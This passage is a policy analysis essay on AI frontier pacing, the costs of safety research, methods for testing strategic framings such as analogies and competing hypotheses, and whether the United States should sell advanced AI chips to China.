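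| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

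A 14-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new model. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. All these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research, and Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide ranges.

Amodei and his critics draw different conclusions because they compare the delay with different things. Amodei compares it with Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival. If that lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Lifland compares the delay with the time needed to make superintelligence safe, which he thinks is many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

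Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. The measures also look small next to the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in his first essay on pacing.

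But a delay can be useful even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later, because of the work done during the delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks on security and that stops someone from stealing its next model, the world is safer on the day that model is ready. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing.

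Outsiders can't easily check how a company spends the time, or whether it would have started sooner without the safety concerns. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are in a better position to check these things.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because the same essay proposed rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

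### What companies spend on safety

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT added less than 2 percent to the computing used in GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that an early imitation stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each is a day's work at one petaflop per second) and the final training run used 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. These figures don't include experiments or the contractors' pay.

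Other safety research costs more and yields no product. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and said that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

That episode shows why the trade-off is real in the short run. A company has a fixed number of chips in any month, and chips running safety experiments can't also train the next product. It can easily promise its safety team chips for next year, but the team will still have to compete for them with everyone else who wants them.

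Good figures for total spending on safety are scarce, but counts of research papers give a rough idea of priorities. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that only about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. That count leaves out research that companies don't publish, which may be a great deal. The same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

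Suppose a company has 300 researchers and raises the number working on safety from 30 to 100. The number working on capabilities falls from 270 to 200, or by 26 percent. If progress were proportional to staff, it would also slow by 26 percent. But researchers often get in each other's way or compete for the same chips, so progress may grow more slowly than staff. If it grew with the square root of staff, it would slow by only 14 percent. The company could also hire replacements over time, though the best researchers are hard to find.

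Anthropic seems to be making a trade like this. According to another comment on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei's essay describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. How much Anthropic gives up will depend partly on what the researchers work on, because some safety research also improves the product.

A safety budget is therefore hard to define as well as to find. OpenAI could have listed the cost of training InstructGPT under safety, because the training made the model more truthful, or under product development, because customers liked it. A company that wanted to look responsible could raise its reported safety spending by relabelling work it already planned to do.

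### When safety makes models more capable

Safety work can even make a model more valuable commercially. The method behind InstructGPT came out of alignment research, and OpenAI used it again for ChatGPT, one of the most successful software products ever. Customers pay for models that follow their instructions and don't make things up.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety also attracts staff. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same thing with customers. He calls this a "race to the top", but adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which implies that the commercial benefits of safety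 do not always outweigh the losses.

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) goes further, arguing that people who want AI to advance quickly should welcome a steadier pace because smoother development is faster in the end. This is plausible when haste causes accidents that halt development. It is less convincing for a slowdown long enough to satisfy Lifland, because that would delay useful AI for years.

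Profitable safety work benefits companies and their customers, since nobody has to force a company to do it. People who think AI is advancing too fast may have mixed feelings, because every safety method that makes models more useful also brings in money for building stronger ones. Ren and colleagues warn that training models to satisfy human preferences can amount to training them to be smarter, because people prefer smart assistants.

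Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the same worry about Amodei's strategy. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, to adopt better safety practices and to build superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate.

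A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following bad ones. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful ones, but its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's when they asked for toxic ones.

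## How can an analyst test whether a framing fits the case?

An analyst can test a framing by applying it to one specific decision and looking for facts it can't explain. "America and China are in a race" is too vague to be wrong, but evidence can count for or against a claim like "Selling these chips to these companies will make America lose its lead."

The test has eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the players. If a government and its companies want different things, list them separately.
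2. List what each player wants, judging by what they do as well as what they say.
3. Look for two outcomes that every player ranks the same way. One such pair shows that the situation isn't zero-sum, though the shared preference may be too weak to matter.
4. Split the bundle into separate goods, since players may clash over one and share an interest in another.
5. Search for options outside the two on offer, by changing the amount, the timing, the recipient or the conditions.
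6. Ask whether the present position lies on the trade-off frontier. If it doesn't, some change would improve both goods.
7. Write down what each framing predicts and what would count against it, preferably before looking at the evidence.
8. Compare the cost of being wrong each way.

Splitting the bundle often reveals that the original decision was really two. It is then best to start again with each.

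### Checking an analogy against the facts

Many framings rest on an analogy, such as a new space race or a new Manhattan Project. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They recommended then listing the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one before drawing any lesson.

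They also recommended asking what new facts would change one's mind. They named this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the American government on swine flu in 1976. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and were considering vaccinating the whole country. Alexander asked what evidence would make them reconsider, and got no clear answer. The pandemic never came. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and a few hundred of them developed a rare form of paralysis.

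Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy among President Lyndon Johnson's advisers. It led them to see the conflict as a foreign invasion that American troops could repel, but also to fear that going too far could bring China into the war. Khong thinks this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and an all-out attack. Khong answers sceptics who suspect that leaders choose a policy first and an analogy afterwards by arguing that the advisers relied on the same analogies in private, when they had no public to persuade.

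In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote about how Vietnam differed from Korea. America had fought in Korea with United Nations backing, for a stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. Ball was right about the differences but lost the argument, so identifying the differences correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision.

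Cold War export controls, like today's chip controls, aimed to deny a rival advanced technology. Abiri cites a 2023 review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that the old controls had much effect on Soviet technology. The supply of advanced chips is easier to police than the wide range of goods the West withheld from the Soviet Union, because one company in Taiwan makes most of those chips, using machines from one Dutch company. But China is far richer than the Soviet Union was and has a much stronger electronics industry. The first difference makes chip controls more likely to work than the old controls and the second makes them less likely to, so the Soviet record is weak evidence of how well they will work.

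### Does it help to look for evidence against each hypothesis?

The best-known method for step 7 is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. In Heuer's example, a doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is.

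Experiments on the method have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among people with no experience in intelligence work. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts who used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

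A much simpler technique worked better in the same study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 percent. So Heuer's table is useful for finding informative evidence, but averaging several people's separate estimates is a better way to arrive at the probabilities. The eight steps can expose a weak argument, but nobody has tested them as a whole, and there is no evidence that people who follow them reach better decisions.

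### What can a simulation game show?

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the game world. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal one another's work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

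The game's designers concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This is weak evidence about the real world, because they also wrote the rules. If the rules make hurried projects more likely to go wrong, racing will end badly more often no matter how the teams play. The findings also come from the impressions of the people who ran the sessions. Players may also gamble more freely when nobody can get hurt.

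Games are more useful for finding options that an analyst has missed. Schelling, who ran games about a Berlin crisis for American officials in 1961, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Someone playing Beijing might think of turning down American chips, a move that an analyst in Washington could easily overlook.

### Should the United States sell advanced AI chips to China?

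American chip policy has had more than one aim from the start. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the first broad controls by citing military uses. Six days later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau said at a briefing that it wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That aim requires blocking almost everyone in China, whereas keeping chips out of weapons might only require blocking particular buyers.

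In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. It probably does so because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect the next month. Sellers must show that exports won't delay orders from American customers. For any given chip, they can ship China at most half as many as they ship to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

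The US tightened its policy again in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal that heightened fears about Chinese companies renting its chips in Southeast Asia, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to China-based companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule's stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced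 models on American chips.

The decision therefore has several parts: how powerful the chips can be, how many of them Chinese companies can have, whether the companies buy or rent them, and what they use them for.

### What do the players want?

Chinese technology companies want a lot of American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked permission to ship 3.4 million of them to China, and the Trump administration approved 879,000. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The Pentagon lists both as companies with ties to the Chinese military.

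The Chinese government seems to want far fewer. It has encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of American export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take some in August, but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the published licence records are marked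 "Approved, not shipped", so 879,000 is the most those licences allow and is weak evidence of how many chips China has received.

Beijing's reluctance is hard to explain under the zero-sum reading. If chip sales help China exactly as much as they hurt America, Beijing should take every chip it can get. Instead, it restricts the trade, as many American security officials also want to do. Either one side is mistaken about its own interests, or the two sides care about different things.

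The two sides are most likely looking at different periods. American critics of the chip sales worry about the models China could train in the next two years, while Beijing worries about depending on an American supplier for the next ten. A large sale could give China more computing power in 2027 and a weaker chip industry in 2035, so both governments could be right to dislike it.

### What the controls have slowed and what they have spurred

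China makes far fewer AI chips than it needs, partly because of export controls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, also has high costs. According to the Asia Society, its most advanced process is 40 to 50 percent more expensive than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and the share of its chips that work is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls.

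SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, rates China's capacity more highly. It calculates that if China's advanced factories made nothing else, they could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate can still be right, because a processor without enough fast memory is of little use for large models.

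The controls have also encouraged China to replace American technology. TrendForce, a market research firm cited by CSIS, projects that Chinese manufacturers' share of the country's AI chip market will rise to 50 percent in 2026. But that share could rise without any increase in Chinese production. If Chinese factories made 400,000 chips in both years while imports fell from 600,000 to 400,000, their share would rise from 40 to 50 percent.

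The actions of Chinese companies are better evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards self-sufficiency in chips. The Cipher Brief adds that China has pursued this goal for decades, so the controls strengthened an existing effort. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have also learned to build models that need less computing power. They will keep that skill if they later get more chips.

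On the American side, Abiri cites a CSIS study of 30 firms that found no harm to innovation from the controls.

Geopolitical Monitor argues that chip controls both delay a Chinese alternative to American AI hardware and make one inevitable. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can hold it back. *Who Does Withholding Delay* points out that the controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

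### How much would the approved chips matter?

The effect of chip sales depends on how many chips are sold. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

The approved total is less than a third of that but still large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and the United States about 6.89 million. An H200 does roughly two-fifths as many calculations per second as a B300, so if all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 350,000 B300s. That is between two and six times Huawei's estimated output for the year, and about 5 percent of America's.

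The sales are therefore small relative to America's computing power but enormous relative to China's, which is a strong reason to refuse them for anyone who cares about the ratio between the two. The commercial gain is more modest. At $30,000 a chip, the sales would bring in about $26 billion, of which the government would take $6.6 billion.

### Is the chip trade a zero-sum contest or a stag hunt?

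On the zero-sum reading, computing power determines who leads in AI, so each chip sold to China helps it catch up, and the United States should refuse to sell. Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, reject this in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They say a race is a contest over something only one side can enjoy, and AI doesn't fit because anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models. They compare AI to a stag hunt, in which the two countries do best by cooperating. The benefits they see are preventing dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat, and gaining from commercial development.

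Their argument is reasonable for accidents but weak for chips. Two countries can run the same model at once but can't use the same chip, so chips fail the argument's own test. Even when a good is easy to share, that alone doesn't make the situation a stag hunt, which depends on how the players rank the outcomes. A method for breaking into a rival's computers is also easy to copy, but two hostile states would not both be better off if both had it.

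A stag hunt also requires both sides to cooperate. Babic and Wong don't say what China would do in return for American chips to make the hunt succeed. A sale could be a stag hunt if, in return, China allowed inspections of its largest data centres or promised to report accidents, but a sale for money alone requires only payment from China.

Heuer's table helps to sort the evidence.

| Evidence | Zero-sum reading | Stag hunt reading |
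|---|---|---|
| Chinese models trail by six to nine months after four years of controls | Fits | Fits |
| The approved chips could multiply China's supply | Fits | Fits, if China offers something in return |
| Beijing has let in few H200s | Fits badly | Fits badly |
| The governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents without a deal on chips | Fits badly | Fits for accidents, but not for chips |

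The six-to-nine-month gap, which senators cited in a letter described by EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), appears constantly in this debate. Like the fever in Heuer's example, it fits more than one explanation, so it does not settle the debate. Supporters of the controls can say that China would have caught up without them, and opponents can say that four years of controls have gained only a few months.

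The incident channel is more informative. If the whole relationship were zero-sum, neither government would have wanted the channel. If cooperation on safety depended on open trade in chips, the two governments should have found it harder to agree on the channel while the controls stayed in place. The two leaders also met three days after the November tightening, although Beijing called the new rule "economic coercion". One episode can't prove much, but it suggests that America can refuse to sell chips without giving up all cooperation on accidents.

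Four further facts would help to decide between the readings:

- What Chinese buyers do with the chips. If they mostly use them to recommend videos and run existing models, the sales matter less for the frontier.
- Whether a lead of several months could be decisive. If it couldn't, a faster Chinese catch-up would cost America much less.
- How soon China can solve its memory shortage. Once it can make enough chips, refusing to sell will give up income without holding China back much.
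- Whether Beijing would trade something for chips. A serious offer of inspections would be strong evidence for the stag hunt reading.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) offers some evidence on the first of these. It concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power when training frontier models, at least in the short term.

### Looking for a better option than selling or refusing

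The November rule already distinguishes between uses of chips. Data centres that run commercial recommendation systems for Chinese companies may qualify for an exemption if they report their activities. A Chinese shopping site could then rent many chips to suggest products, while a company training a frontier model would need a licensed data centre.

Renting chips to Chinese companies could also give America more control than selling them, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while the US government can't switch off chips that are already in China. Yet the administration has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies while making large rentals harder. If it replaced some of those sales with rentals in data centres that American inspectors could check, American companies might earn about as much with less risk to security.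 In that case the present policy is below the trade-off frontier. The improvement depends on the inspections, because without them a Chinese company could rent chips through a subsidiary and hide what it was training.

The last step is to compare the possible mistakes. America might sell the chips and then find that computing power was decisive, or refuse and find that it wasn't. If selling wrongly would be four times as bad as refusing wrongly, refusing is the better choice when the chance that computing power is decisive exceeds 20 percent. If the mistakes would be equally bad, that chance has to exceed 50 percent.

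At present, the evidence favours tight limits on large sales. Refusing to sell is more effective because China can't replace the missing chips quickly. It also leaves America free to sell next year, whereas chips already sold can't be taken back. But waiting has a lasting downside, because a Chinese chip industry that develops under the controls won't disappear when they end. Someone who is confident that a lead of a few months is worthless could reasonably prefer to sell.

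### When "false dichotomy" is itself the mistake

The claim that a choice is a false dichotomy also needs checking. People who make it should be able to say who holds the either-or view, what option would provide both goods, and what downsides that option would have.

Calling a framing a false dichotomy can hide a real trade-off. In announcing the January rule, Kessler said that selling H200s under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and that export controls should evolve "while protecting national security" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). He didn't use the words "false dichotomy", but he implied that America need not choose between sales and security. The conditions help to ensure that the chips are what the seller claims and that banned users don't get access to them, but they don't limit what an approved Chinese developer can train. If Tang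 and Tran are right, America gives up some of its lead in return for the sales, though that may be a good bargain.

Babic and Wong promise gains to everyone without enough evidence. They answer the objection that chip sales would strengthen Beijing at America's expense by saying that American households would get cheaper electronics and that America would gain leverage from the world's dependence on its technology. They give no figures for either benefit. H200 chips go into data centres, so it isn't clear why selling them to China would make anything cheaper for an American family. The leverage is also doubtful when Beijing is telling companies to avoid American chips.

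Sometimes critics of a zero-sum framing attack a view that hardly anyone holds. In a speech in London in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Few opponents of AI regulation had said that a country could have only one of these. Even the Cato Institute relies on existing laws to protect people from AI. It objects that new rules would do more harm than good, and saying that America can have both doesn't answer that objection.

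Herbosch uses the charge more carefully by naming specific procedural duties, such as record-keeping, and admitting that they have a cost. A critic can then dispute how large that cost is.
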